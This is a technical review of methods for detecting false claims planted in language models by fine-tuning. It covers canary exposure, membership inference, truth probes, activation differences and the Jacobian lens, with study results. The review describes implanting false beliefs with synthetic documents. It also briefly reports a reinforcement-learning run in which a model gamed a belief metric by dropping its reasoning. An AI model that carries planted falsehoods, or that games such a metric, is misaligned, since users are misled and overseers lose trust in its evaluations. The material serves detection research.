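The canary method works because all nine-digit numbers are equally plausible, which is seldom true of the alternatives to a false claim. A model that has never seen the cake claim will rank 450°F above 437°F because 450°F is a common oven setting. If the tester lists only the usual settings, from 300°F to 500°F in steps of 25°F, there are nine candidates and exposure cannot exceed 3.2. Even if all nine were equally plausible, a claim the model had never seen would rank first by chance one time in nine.

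A claim that contains a less familiar number is easier to test. In the experiment with false Facebook posts, the planted figure was 183 people charged with lighting fires. A tester could put every whole number from 100 to 999 into the same sentence and rank the 900 versions by log-probability. In a hypothetical case where 183 ranks 400th in the reference model and third in the model trained on the posts, its exposure rises from 1.2 to 8.2. The true figure, 24, isn't on the list, so the test can detect this change even if the trained model still assigns the highest probability to 24. Comparing the two models also corrects for any general preference, such as one for round numbers.

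For a claim without a number, the tester has to write the alternatives. For the claim that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane, the alternatives might name other gases. Each should contain about as many tokens as the claim, because every extra token lowers a sentence's log-probability. An experimenter who is planting the claim can avoid most of these difficulties by listing the candidate claims first and then choosing one at random.

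### What a canary's score depends on

Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking the Secret Code*, applied the method to the fine-tuning of chat models at OpenAI. Their canaries were random four-digit codes in the assistant's replies, so there were 10,000 candidates and the maximum exposure was 13.29. They found that the number of times a model was trained on a canary predicted its exposure poorly.

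In one experiment, researchers trained the open model gpt-oss-20b to classify questions from bank customers. When every canary appeared four times in the training data, the median exposure was 3.36. When the data also included canaries that appeared more or less often, some of them much more often, the median for those that appeared four times reached the maximum. A tester who plants many canaries at once could therefore overestimate how well the model would retain any one of them alone.

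Timing mattered too, but its effect depended on the learning rate. The table gives the median exposure of canaries that appeared eight times.

| Learning rate | First fifth of training | Middle fifth | Last fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 3.68 | 8.74 | 13.29 |
| Falling during training | 8.76 | 8.16 | 1.32 |

A claim that appears near the end of training has little time to fade, which is an argument against the dilution view. But if the learning rate has already fallen close to zero by then, the model hardly learns the claim.

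Whether the user's message contained the code during training had the largest effect. When it did, the model could copy the code into its reply, and after 64 encounters median exposure was still below 1.2 in tests that hid the code. When the researchers blanked out the code in the user's message, the model had to supply it, and exposure reached the maximum by 16 encounters. The models that had learned to copy also copied a substitute code when one appeared in the prompt.

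If false claims behave like these codes, a claim that the assistant repeats while summarising a user's document should leave a much weaker trace than one it states unprompted. Slocum and colleagues trained models only to pretend that false claims were true, using prompts that already contained the false story. This may also be why those models did not retain the claims.

### Membership inference

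Canaries are useful only to someone who controls the training data. Membership inference asks whether a given text was in the training data, and a tester can apply it to any suspect text. The simplest method is to look for texts with a low loss, but models also predict clichés and legal notices well when they haven't seen the particular copy. A reference model corrects for this. The usual score is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, here divided by the number of tokens, T:

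score(x) = (1/T) × [log p(x) in the fine-tuned model − log p(x) in the reference model]

The tester classifies a text as seen if its score is above a threshold. To set the threshold, the tester scores texts known to be unseen and decides what share of them can acceptably be misclassified as seen. *Memorization in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2025) uses the model before fine-tuning as the reference and allows a false positive rate of up to 10%. Stricter tests allow 1%.

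Here is an example with invented numbers.

| Text | Log-probability per token, fine-tuned model | Log-probability per token, reference model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal notice, not in the data | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Recipe at 450°F, in the data | −2.1 | −2.6 | 0.5 |

Judged by loss alone, the legal notice looks like the training text. The score correctly picks out the recipe.

An average over all the tokens hides much of the evidence, though. Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026), in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, instead examined only the positions where the fine-tuned model's top guess is still wrong. Training pushes the correct token up in proportion to 1 − p, where p is its current probability, so tokens that the model already predicts well barely move. A planted falsehood often produces just such an error, as when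 "450" appears in the text but the model's top guess is still "350". Their score divides the total rise in log-probability at these positions by the total fall:

error-zone score = (sum of the rises) / (sum of the falls)

They fine-tuned models on 10,000 passages of news text and measured how many the test identified when it wrongly flagged 1% of unseen passages.

| Model | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
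|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 82.6% | 1.5% |
| GPT-2-XL (1.5 billion) | 98.6% | 7.7% |
| Llama 2 (7 billion) | 99.0% | 17.6% |

Full fine-tuning left the two larger models with a trace of almost every passage, while LoRA left far weaker traces. Ilić and colleagues tested only one LoRA configuration, at rank 16. Slocum and colleagues used adapters to implant most of their beliefs, so the weak LoRA traces are not evidence that adapters keep false claims out. A model can learn a claim from thousands of documents without keeping a detectable trace of any one of them.

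Chen, Du and colleagues compared the two models' losses over many short stretches of tokens and counted the stretches where the fine-tuned model had the lower loss (*Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models*, 2026). Their method identified an average of 14.6% of training texts across eleven data sets at a false positive rate of 1%, compared with 5.2% for the best earlier method.

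They also measured how much of the score does not depend on having seen a text. After they fine-tuned a model on educational articles, log-probability per token rose by 0.393 on the training articles and by 0.331 on unseen articles of the same kind. Most of the gain therefore came from learning the subject and style. The largest gains were on technical terms and were about equally common in seen and unseen articles. If a tester finds that a cake recipe is more likely under a fine-tuned model than under its earlier version, this may show only that the fine-tuning data contained recipes.

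### Fainter traces in large training sets

Membership inference works much worse on pretraining data, which models usually see only once among billions of other words. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained over 4,000 reference models to test whether better methods would help. For models of up to a billion parameters trained for one epoch on the recommended amount of text, the AUC stayed below 0.7, where 0.5 is random guessing. When they trained a 140-million-parameter model for ten epochs, the AUC rose from 0.573 after the first epoch to 0.797 after the last. Fine-tuning often involves several epochs on a small data set, which helps explain why membership inference works better on fine-tuning data.

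Hayes and colleagues also checked whether the texts they could detect would ever appear in the model's output. Of the 1,000 texts with the highest scores, 713 had been in the training data. The researchers gave the model the first 50 tokens of each and computed the probability that it would continue with the next 50. Even for the training text that was easiest to extract, this probability was about 1 in 100,000. A tester would have needed about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of seeing that continuation once.

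In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest measurement of how a single encounter with a document affects a model. They repeated a late stage of the training of OLMo 2, an open model with 1 billion parameters, using the same 50 billion tokens in the same order except for some inserted documents. They had paired documents by source, length and difficulty, then randomly chosen one from each pair to insert. The published model, trained on the original text, served as a nearly perfect reference.

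After a single encounter, the log-probability of an inserted document rose by an average of 0.0221 per token more than that of its partner. A difference of that size makes a ten-token sentence about 25% more likely. The inserted document gained more than its partner in 85.4% of pairs, which is strong evidence that a single encounter has an effect. But gains varied so much between documents that the standard score identified only 3.8% of inserted documents at a 1% false positive rate. If one in 500 suspect documents had been in the training data, fewer than one in 100 of the documents flagged by the test would have been in it.

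Detection is easier when the model has encountered a text repeatedly or when the tester pools many texts. Among scientific papers, the effect grew almost in proportion to the number of encounters, up to 32, and the test detected 79% of papers that the model had encountered eight times. Banaei and colleagues calculated that 13 matched pairs are enough for an 80% chance of detecting that a whole collection was in the data. A tester with several dozen articles about the same hoax might therefore show that the model had trained on the collection, but not on any particular article. The test would need 87 pairs if it used a more realistic reference, the published version of the model from before this training stage.

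The same experiment shows that testing only at the end of training can miss forgetting. Documents from the first sixth of the run lost about 79% of their peak gain by the end, while those from the last sixth lost only 18%. Their final gains were almost equal, though, because the early documents, trained at a higher learning rate, had peaked about four times as high. Later instruction tuning and reinforcement learning, which turn a model into an assistant, removed only about 11% of the average effect that remained.

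### Benchmarks that separated texts by date

Several older methods appeared to work well on pretrained models because the tests were flawed. Researchers often lacked unseen texts from the same source as the training data, so they used newer ones. WikiMIA, a widely used benchmark, took its "seen" texts from Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 and its "unseen" texts from pages about events after the start of 2023. A method could score well just by telling old text from new.

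Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) demonstrated the problem in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, using classifiers that had no access to a language model. On WikiMIA, checking the dates mentioned in each text identified 52.3% of the seen texts at a 5% false positive rate. A classifier based on word counts identified 94.7%, compared with 43.2% for the best published method that used a model. Their simple methods beat the best published results on all eight benchmarks they tested. Even texts written one month apart differed detectably. Scientific papers from March 2023, when GPT-4 was released, were about 25 times as likely to contain "GPT-4" or a certain conference label as papers from February.

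Banaei and colleagues' coin toss avoids this flaw. In their pairs, methods without a reference model did little better than chance, with AUCs of at most 0.566. A version of the flaw did affect one group, in which they inserted papers in the typesetting language LaTeX and compared them with unseen papers extracted from PDF files. The reference model, which had trained on none of these papers, separated the two sets with an AUC of 0.84, so the comparison reflected the difference in file format rather than the effect of training.

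Experiments with planted claims can make the same mistake. If the documents stating the claim are machine-written and the comparison texts are ordinary web pages, a difference in score may reflect the style of the documents. A fairer design generates all the documents in the same way and holds back a random half from fine-tuning. Researchers can also check the design by running the test on the reference model, whose average scores should be about the same for both halves.

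### Seen, reworded and believed

Evidence that a model saw a text doesn't show that the model treats the text's claims as true. An article that debunks the 450°F figure can leave as strong a trace as one that recommends it, and both can make the words "bake cakes at 450°F" more likely. Verbatim memory and belief would each raise the probability of the training sentence, so the score can't distinguish between them.

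A model may also have retained a claim even if the probability of the exact test sentence changes little. Banaei and colleagues trained a model on the LaTeX text of some inserted papers, then tested it on the PDF text of the same papers. Only about 35% of the effect carried over, with a 95% confidence interval from 10% to 53%. Paraphrases share fewer words than two formats of one paper do, and Shilov and colleagues found that each paraphrase has much less effect than an exact copy.

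Training can also raise the probability of texts the model has never seen. Scientific papers that Banaei and colleagues had kept out of the training data still gained 0.0421 per token, because the model had trained on many similar papers. Papers in the training data gained only 0.0232 more. Membership inference tests whether a text was in the training data, so a good design removes the wider gain. In a test for retention, part of that gain may be the evidence the tester needs, because a model that has learned a claim should give it a higher probability in new wordings too.

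A better test for recall therefore scores many new sentences that state the claim, each with matching sentences that state the alternatives, in both models. If the false version becomes more likely relative to its alternatives only in the training wording, the model has probably retained just that wording. If this also happens in new wordings, the change extends beyond the training wording, but it may still be a loose association between words, like the one that led Sun and colleagues' model to call polluted water vermilion.

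Probabilities can also help test for belief if the tester measures them on practical tasks, for example by comparing a line of smart-oven code that sets 450°F with one that sets 350°F. A higher probability for the false line would show that the claim affects the model's code, even when the effect is too weak to appear in samples. It would not show whether the model would maintain the claim when challenged.

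### Who can read the probabilities

Most of these tests need the probability that the model assigns to text the tester supplies. Anyone with the model's weights can compute it, and Chen and colleagues note that vLLM, a common program for running open models, can also return it. The reference model must also divide text into the same tokens as the model being tested. *What Hard Tokens Reveal* (2026) reports that a token-by-token comparison fell to nearly random performance when the two models had different vocabularies. This limits the use of another company's model as a substitute reference.

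Commercial services usually offer less. According to users in OpenAI's forum, the company's interface returns probabilities for the tokens a model writes, not for text in the prompt. In *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?*, a user reports getting the 20 most likely tokens at each position from the older GPT-4.1 nano. Such a list would probably include "ball" at 2% in the hockey example, but it would omit most of the 900 numbers needed to calculate the exposure of "183".

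Newer models often don't provide even word probabilities. According to *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, OpenAI has not provided log-probabilities for any of its reasoning models since o1-preview. In *GPT-5.1/5.2*, however, a user reports getting them from those two models by turning reasoning off, although the list came back empty when the answer had to follow a fixed data format. These are users' reports about models older than GPT-6, so they don't establish what OpenAI's latest models return. Where an interface returns no probabilities, an outside tester can only estimate them by counting sampled answers.

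## What the model's internal activity reveals

A language model computes its word probabilities through a series of layers, each of which represents every token as a list of numbers called activations. Llama 3.3 70B, the model that Slocum and colleagues used most, has 80 layers, and each list contains 8,192 numbers. Anyone with the model's weights can record its activations while it reads "Cakes bake at 450°F" and check whether they are more like its activations for true sentences or for false ones. If a model repeats the planted figure without representing it as true, its activations might show signs of this even when its answers don't.

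### How a truth probe works

A truth probe is a simple classifier that makes this comparison. The researcher takes a set of statements already labelled true or false, runs each through the model, and records the activations at one layer. Usually these come from the last token, where the model has processed the whole statement. The probe then computes

probability that the statement is true = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

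where h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. To get w·h, the probe multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results. The rest of the formula is the logistic function, which turns any sum into a number between 0 and 1. A sum of zero gives 0.5, a large positive sum gives nearly 1, and a large negative sum gives nearly 0. Training adjusts w and b to fit the labels and leaves the language model unchanged.

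Here is an example with invented numbers and only two activations. The probe's weights are 1.5 and −2, and b is 0.2.

| Model | Statement | Activations | w·h + b | Probability of "true" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | Cakes bake at 350°F | 1.0, −0.4 | 2.5 | 0.92 |
| Before fine-tuning | Cakes bake at 450°F | 0.2, 0.9 | −1.3 | 0.21 |
| After fine-tuning | Cakes bake at 350°F | 0.1, 0.7 | −1.05 | 0.26 |
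| After fine-tuning | Cakes bake at 450°F | 0.9, −0.2 | 1.95 | 0.88 |

A probe learns whatever separates its training examples. If the true statements are shorter than the false ones, the probe might learn to detect length, so researchers also test probes on subjects and sentence types that were not in the training data.

### Planted claims under an ordinary probe

Slocum and colleagues trained their probes on 200 statements that put real things into categories, such as one on whether an entry about a Colombian airline describes a company. These statements were unrelated to the planted claims. The probes also worked on other collections of simple true and false statements.

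The researchers then gave the fine-tuned models 40 two-option questions about each planted claim. For gravity, the options were the inverse-square and inverse-cube laws. They ran each question twice, once with each answer filled in, and counted the claim as believed only if the probe classified the planted answer as true and the real one as false.

By this measure, models fine-tuned on synthetic documents believed most of the claims, except the most egregious. So did models that were only given a persuasive prompt, though these often gave up the claim when challenged. A probe reading therefore depends on the prompt as well as on what the model learned in training. When the researchers added a warning about fine-tuning on false information, the readings fell further in the prompted models than in the fine-tuned ones, which matches the difference in their answers.

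The probes were less reliable when the claim appeared as an ordinary chat reply instead of a chosen option. In that format, they often classified the false version as true even in the original model, which had never been trained on it.

### Probes trained to catch planted claims

An ordinary probe can miss a difference between planted claims and genuine knowledge because it isn't trained to find one. Slocum and colleagues therefore built an "adversarial probe", which looks for any single direction in the activations that separates planted falsehoods from truths.

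Researchers planted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in one copy of Llama 3.1 8B, and used 20 more subjects about which they planted nothing. They trained a probe to separate true from false statements on 59 of the 60 subjects, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for every subject. The probe could therefore identify a planted falsehood only if planted falsehoods had something in common that truths lacked.

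The probe correctly classed most of the planted falsehoods as false. It missed all the false events dated after the model's knowledge cutoff and three of the five dated before it. The claims it missed were the most plausible, and the model's existing knowledge contradicted them least. The probe can use only a weighted sum of activations from one layer, so a more complex classifier might still have found a difference.

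Detecting a planted claim with a probe does not show that the model disbelieves it. A model might represent facts from encyclopedias and news reports differently, and a probe could learn to tell them apart even though the model relies on both. Planted claims might likewise stand out because they came from machine-written text or because the model learned them last.

The 20 planted true facts test whether the probe was simply flagging anything synthetic or recent. They came from the same kind of documents in the same training run, so such a probe would have misclassified them as false. The 20 untouched subjects test whether the probe still recognised ordinary knowledge. When the researchers left the planted true facts out of the probe's training, it caught more of the false events from before the cutoff, so training on synthetic documents evidently leaves a detectable mark unrelated to truth.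 Even then, the probe largely classified two of those events, and all the false events from after the cutoff, as true.

The controls didn't remove every such mark. Slocum and colleagues broke a similar probe down with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into features that people can often interpret. Some of the strongest features responded to false statements and conspiracy theories, as expected of a truth probe. One responded to hypothetical scenarios, which suggests that the model may represent some planted claims a little like "what if" questions. Others responded to normal or conventional things and pushed the probe toward classifying a statement as true. The synthetic documents often present the false claim as a surprising discovery, so the probe may partly have been detecting surprise. The same probe might detect fewer planted falsehoods if they were less sensational.

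### Traces in unrelated text

Both kinds of probe require someone to write statements of the suspected claim. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found a way to look for planted material without knowing what it is. They ran 10,000 random web texts through a model before and after fine-tuning and compared the activations at the middle layer over the first five tokens of each text:

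difference at position j = average over texts of (activations after fine-tuning − activations before)

The average change in the model's internal activity pointed towards the fine-tuning subject, even though the web texts had no particular connection with it.

The researchers examined this difference in two ways. First, they inserted it into a prompt designed to make the model name whatever had been inserted. A model trained on false facts about cakes produced words including "Culinary" and "masterful". Second, they added the difference to the model's activations while it was writing. With this addition, the same model responded to a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist by describing a method of baking cakes.

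One study tested 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, 20 of which had learned false facts from synthetic documents. An agent based on GPT-5 tried to work out what each model had been trained on, and another model graded the agent's description from 1 to 5. For the false-fact models, a description that named only the general subject got a 2, and descriptions that gave specific facts got higher grades.

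| What the agent could use | Grade of at least 2 | Grade of at least 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Activation differences, no questions | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences, 5 questions | 91% | 30% |
| 50 questions only | 39% | 1% |

In the last row, the agent could also put every question to the original model, so having a reference model to chat with was not enough. The activation differences usually identified a subject, such as baking, and much less often a particular claim, such as 450°F. Knowing the subject is still useful because a tester can then question the model closely about it. The tester also doesn't need the exact earlier version of the model, since comparing with the version from before any chat training worked about as well in ten of the false-fact models.

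Minder and colleagues think the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training document is about baking, a model can lower its loss by shifting its predictions slightly towards baking on every input. To check this, they replaced the fine-tuned model's activations along that direction with the original model's. This made the model worse at predicting the fine-tuning documents and, in two of the three models tested, better at predicting ordinary web text.

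Mixing in other text should then weaken the trace, because a constant bias towards baking is a disadvantage on pages about anything else. Adding just one web page for every ten synthetic documents weakened it considerably, and with equal numbers of each, the agent's average grade no longer exceeded 2 in any setting. The models mostly kept their false beliefs, although the smallest Llama model lost some of its belief along with the trace. Slocum and colleagues likewise found that diluting 8,000 synthetic documents with web text made the planted subject less prominent in the activations but preserved the belief, whereas using fewer documents weakened both.

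Minder and colleagues found little or no trace in models fine-tuned for general conversation, so finding no trace in such a model gives almost no evidence about whether it has retained a stray false statement.

### Words that surface in the middle layers

Sutradhar and Roger used the Jacobian lens to look for signs of disbelief. This tool from Anthropic translates a middle layer's activations into words. For each layer, the lens has a matrix J that approximates how a small change in that layer's activations would change those at the final layer. Multiplying the activations by J and applying the model's usual last step gives a ranking of words, which aren't necessarily words the model is about to write.

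The researchers counted how many of the ten highest-ranked tokens were on a list of words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken". The list included many Chinese equivalents because the model, Qwen3-8B, is Chinese. They took the count at one point, just after the model had read a fact in its prompt, and averaged it over layers 16 to 28 of the model's 36.

| Model | Fact in the prompt | Average count of falsity words |
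|---|---|---|
| Original | True | 0.007 |
| Original | False | 0.534 |
| Trained on one false fact | The same false fact | 0.006 |
| Trained on one false fact | A false fact planted in another model | 0.324 |
| Trained on many facts, each given in a tag | A new false fact in the tag | 0.013 |

In models trained on synthetic documents, a false fact produced as few words about falsity in the lens output as a true fact did in the original model. Lenses fitted separately to each trained model gave similar results, so the drop did not occur just because the lens fit the changed models poorly.

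The count agreed with behaviour in comparisons between whole models. The original model maintained a false fact from its prompt through two objections in 0.6% of conversations, while the models trained to accept tagged facts did so in about half. The count was less dependable for comparing facts within one model. After a further stage of reinforcement learning, the model abandoned facts with higher counts more often (a rank correlation of −0.37), but before that stage there was no relationship. A low count is also weaker evidence than a high one, because a model could represent a statement as doubtful without any word on the list ranking in the top ten.

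Sutradhar and Roger used the lens partly because they no longer fully trusted their other measurements. Their main measure of belief was whether the model used a false fact without mentioning the prompt, and they had rewarded that same behaviour during reinforcement learning. They warn that optimising a model against a measure of belief makes later scores on it harder to trust. In one failed run, the model stopped reasoning almost entirely and reached a perfect belief score. In another failed setup, 17% of the rewarded answers weren't genuine cases of belief. The lens was a more independent check because it had no part in the reward. It would probably lose that advantage if a developer began rewarding low falsity counts too.

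### Damage to the separation of true from false

Training also seems to have made the models less ready to register falsity in general, not only in the planted claims. In the table, models trained on one false fact produced about 40% fewer falsity words than the original model when they read false facts they had not been trained on. Sutradhar and Roger found a larger drop with simple false statements placed in the prompt without a tag, from 1.74 in the original model to between 0.31 and 0.34 in their trained models.

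The test of real and fictional names, which uses word probabilities, shows more clearly what changed. The figures for the models trained on a single false fact are averages over 25 models.

| Names | Model | Average probability of "real", real names | Average probability of "real", fictional names | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous fiction | Original | 0.994 | 0.002 | 0.992 |
| Famous fiction | One false fact | 0.988 | 0.063 | 0.925 |
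| Newly invented | Original | 0.946 | 0.008 | 0.938 |
| Newly invented | One false fact | 0.963 | 0.343 | 0.620 |

The models became much more willing to accept made-up things as real, such as a mineral called orrenite, but they did not start doubting real things and still mostly recognised Hogwarts as fiction. This makes sense if the synthetic documents taught them that an unfamiliar name in a confident text usually refers to something real. The model trained on many tagged facts kept more of the distinction between real and made-up things, with a separation of 0.842 on the invented names.

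The extent of the damage probably depends on the model and the amount of text. Slocum and colleagues trained ordinary truth probes on their fine-tuned 70-billion-parameter models, and the probes still separated unrelated true and false statements well, so planting a false fact had not erased that distinction. No one has shown that a few false sentences in a large mixed data set would blur it either. Where blurring does occur, a tester could detect this form of retention without guessing the false claim, by comparing how readily the model accepts invented names before and after fine-tuning.

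### Whether models know more than they answer

Searching a model's internal activity for retained falsehoods relies partly on the idea that the model can hold information its answers do not reveal. Researchers disagree about how common this is.

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, argue that it is common, and they give it an exact definition. For one question, take every pair made up of a correct answer and a plausible wrong one. The model's knowledge, according to a given way of scoring answers, is

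K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs)

A model has hidden knowledge if a score based on its internal activity gives a higher average K than every score based on its output probabilities.

The study tested three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. It sampled 1,000 answers to each question, used another model to mark them, and added the correct answer if it had not come up. The internal score came from a linear probe trained on other questions. One question asked who produces the Volvo B58, a bus made by Volvo Buses. BMW makes an engine with the same code, and Gemma 2 9B gave the answer "BMW" a probability of 0.76. The question had two correct and four wrong candidate answers, which made eight pairs of one correct and one wrong answer.

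| Way of scoring the answers | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | 3 of 8 |
| Probability of the answer, adjusted for length | 2 of 8 |
| Probability of "True" when asked to check the answer | 5 of 8 |
| Probe on internal activity | 8 of 8 |

Across all the questions, K averaged 40% higher with the probe than with the best output score. The gap was 57% for Gemma but 14% for Llama. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced the correct answer in 1,000 attempts.

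Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) argue in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* that most such gaps have a simpler cause. They gave small models the premises of a logical argument and asked them to answer YES or NO to whether a conclusion followed. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and each of the others differed from a valid one by a single change of meaning. Qwen3-0.6B answered YES every time, so it appeared unable to tell valid conclusions from invalid ones, yet a probe could separate them very well.

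But so could the model's output scores. The researchers computed the margin

margin = score of YES − score of NO

where each score is the raw number from which the model calculates the word's probability. The model answers YES whenever the margin is above zero. Its margins were higher for valid conclusions but above zero for all 1,200, so the answer never changed. Moving the cut-off from zero to about 2.9, a value chosen on other arguments, raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Showing the model four worked examples had almost the same effect and worked mainly by shifting the margins back to around zero.

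The next table gives the chance that a valid conclusion scores higher than an invalid one (the AUC), which doesn't depend on the cut-off.

| Model | Accuracy of its answers | AUC of the output margin | AUC of the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 50.0% | 0.887 | 0.964 |
| Qwen3-4B | 93.2% | 0.979 | 0.989 |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.8% | 0.980 | 0.989 |

In the larger models, the probe added about 0.01. The 8-billion-parameter model scored lower than the smaller one mainly because 113 of its answers contained neither YES nor NO.

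The cut-off can't explain the results of Gekhman and colleagues, though, because they compared the order of candidate answers to the same question, and adding a constant to every score leaves the order unchanged. Another finding by Villuri and colleagues is a more serious challenge to probing studies in general. When models wrote their own conclusions, a classifier that used only ten visible features of the text, such as its length and format, predicted correctness at least as well as the probes did. The models often failed by writing fragments, which are easy to spot without looking inside the model. A probe that appears to detect hidden knowledge may be responding to features like these.

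The gap between the probe and the margin also depended on the task. Villuri and colleagues had models check where an ant would end up after a series of moves on a grid, and chose wrong positions that had no features marking them as wrong. For the smallest model on short paths, the probe reached 0.704 and the margin 0.587, a larger difference than on the logic task. On long paths both were close to chance, so there was little hidden knowledge to find.

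Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, come down on the side of Gekhman and colleagues. They took 50 questions with correct and wrong answers and computed

direction = average over questions of [activations for the correct answer − mean activations for the wrong answers]

They then scored new answers by how far their activations lay along this direction. In five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, selecting answers by this score was correct more often than selecting them by log-probability, by up to 32 percentage points on science questions. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the improvement was 38 to 52 points.

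The comparison somewhat favours the paper's method, because it had 50 labelled examples and the log-probability score had none. The paper also describes the TruthfulQA direction as separating cautious answers from overconfident ones, which could partly be a difference in wording. Directions from different tasks were nearly unrelated in most of the models, and using the one from science questions led to worse choices on a sentence-completion test.

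The advantage disappeared with free-form answers. When models wrote five answers to each trivia question and the direction was used to pick one, accuracy was 35.3%, compared with 36.0% for the models' ordinary answers. Picking a correct answer whenever the five included one would have given 46.7%. Armstrong and colleagues attribute the failure to the answers being longer and unlike the short ones used to compute the direction.

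### What carries over to planted falsehoods

None of these three studies planted a false claim. They tested facts learned in pretraining, reasoning, and benchmark questions, in models with at most 9 billion parameters.

The same cut-off problem should arise here. A model that tends to answer YES will agree that cakes bake at 450°F even if it didn't retain the claim, and one that tends to answer NO will deny it even if it did. Comparing the margin between YES and NO in the fine-tuned model with the margin in a reference model removes most of this bias and requires only output probabilities.

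Gekhman and colleagues found that a model can rank a true answer first internally yet never produce it in 1,000 samples. The same might happen with a false claim planted in fine-tuning data, but nobody has measured how often. Their probe scores whether the model treats an answer as correct, so it could detect a hidden belief but would probably miss a claim the model had only memorized verbatim.

Probes used to test for planted claims may also fail on unfamiliar formats and tasks. Slocum and colleagues' probes were less reliable on chat replies than on multiple-choice answers, and the direction found by Armstrong and colleagues stopped working on longer text. A probe trained on short factual statements might misclassify a false temperature in the middle of a recipe.

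Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, adapted a forensic test in which an examiner shows a suspect the true detail of a crime among several decoys and looks for a stronger reaction to the true one. The method gives a model a question with several candidate answers and uses the model's internal activity to identify which answer it has learned as correct. Across eight models, balanced accuracy was between 0.70 and 0.87, compared with 0.25 for guessing. Accuracy stayed high when models had been trained or told not to reveal what they had learned. After unlearning, which is training meant to remove specific facts, it fell to the level measured for facts the models had not learned. The method could help detect a planted claim that a fine-tuned model does not reveal in its answers, provided that the tester includes the claim among the candidates.

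### Tracing facts back to the training data

In most of these studies, researchers don't know whether a particular fact was in the model's training data. Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LUMOS*, used OLMo 2, whose training data are public, to connect exposure to a fact with the model's internal activity and answers. They searched the data for exact matches of names, some common and others appearing exactly once, and wrote multiple-choice questions about them. For unseen material, they used events from after the model's release.

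For rare facts, internal activity separated correct from incorrect answers with a score of 84%, but the models expressed the facts in only 54% of cases. The gap narrowed in larger models. A single mention is about as much exposure as an accidental falsehood in one document would get, so the result suggests that rare claims can leave internal traces that a tester would miss by questioning the model. This isn't proof, because there was no reference model trained without those documents, and a probe might get some of its score from how plausible the options sound. The two percentages also measure different things, so the difference between them doesn't measure hidden knowledge.

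The framework distinguishes between two kinds of wrong answers about facts that were in the training data. Strong internal signals suggest that the model kept the fact but failed to retrieve it, while weak ones suggest that the fact is gone. Applied to a planted claim, this distinction would help show whether the model has forgotten the claim or only has trouble retrieving it.

Ye and colleagues also compared performance on seen and unseen facts. The largest model, with 32 billion parameters, correctly answered 80% to 83% of questions about seen facts and about 44% of those about unseen ones. Part of this difference arises because the researchers had removed every question about unseen facts that any of the models answered correctly in open form.

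### What each method needs

The test with invented names uses only word probabilities, but all the other methods need the fine-tuned model's weights, and most need a good deal more.

| Method | Other requirements | Guess at the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary truth probe | Labelled true and false statements, and preferably the earlier model for comparison | Needed |
| Adversarial probe | Many planted falsehoods and planted truths, all already identified | Needed |
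| Activation differences | The earlier model and some ordinary text | Not needed |
| Jacobian lens | Ordinary text to fit the lens, and the earlier model for comparison | Needed |
| Ranking or recognising answers | Labelled questions and a list of plausible alternatives | Needed |
| Tracing facts from the training data | The full training data | Not needed in advance, since the data can supply claims to test |
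| Real or invented names | Word probabilities from the fine-tuned and earlier models | Not needed |

A tester who has both models but doesn't know what was planted could use activation differences to find the subject, then test particular claims about it with a probe or log-probabilities. This should work best on a model trained narrowly on one falsehood. If a varied data set contains only a few false sentences, the activation differences probably won't reveal the subject, and the tester would have to look for likely claims in the training data.
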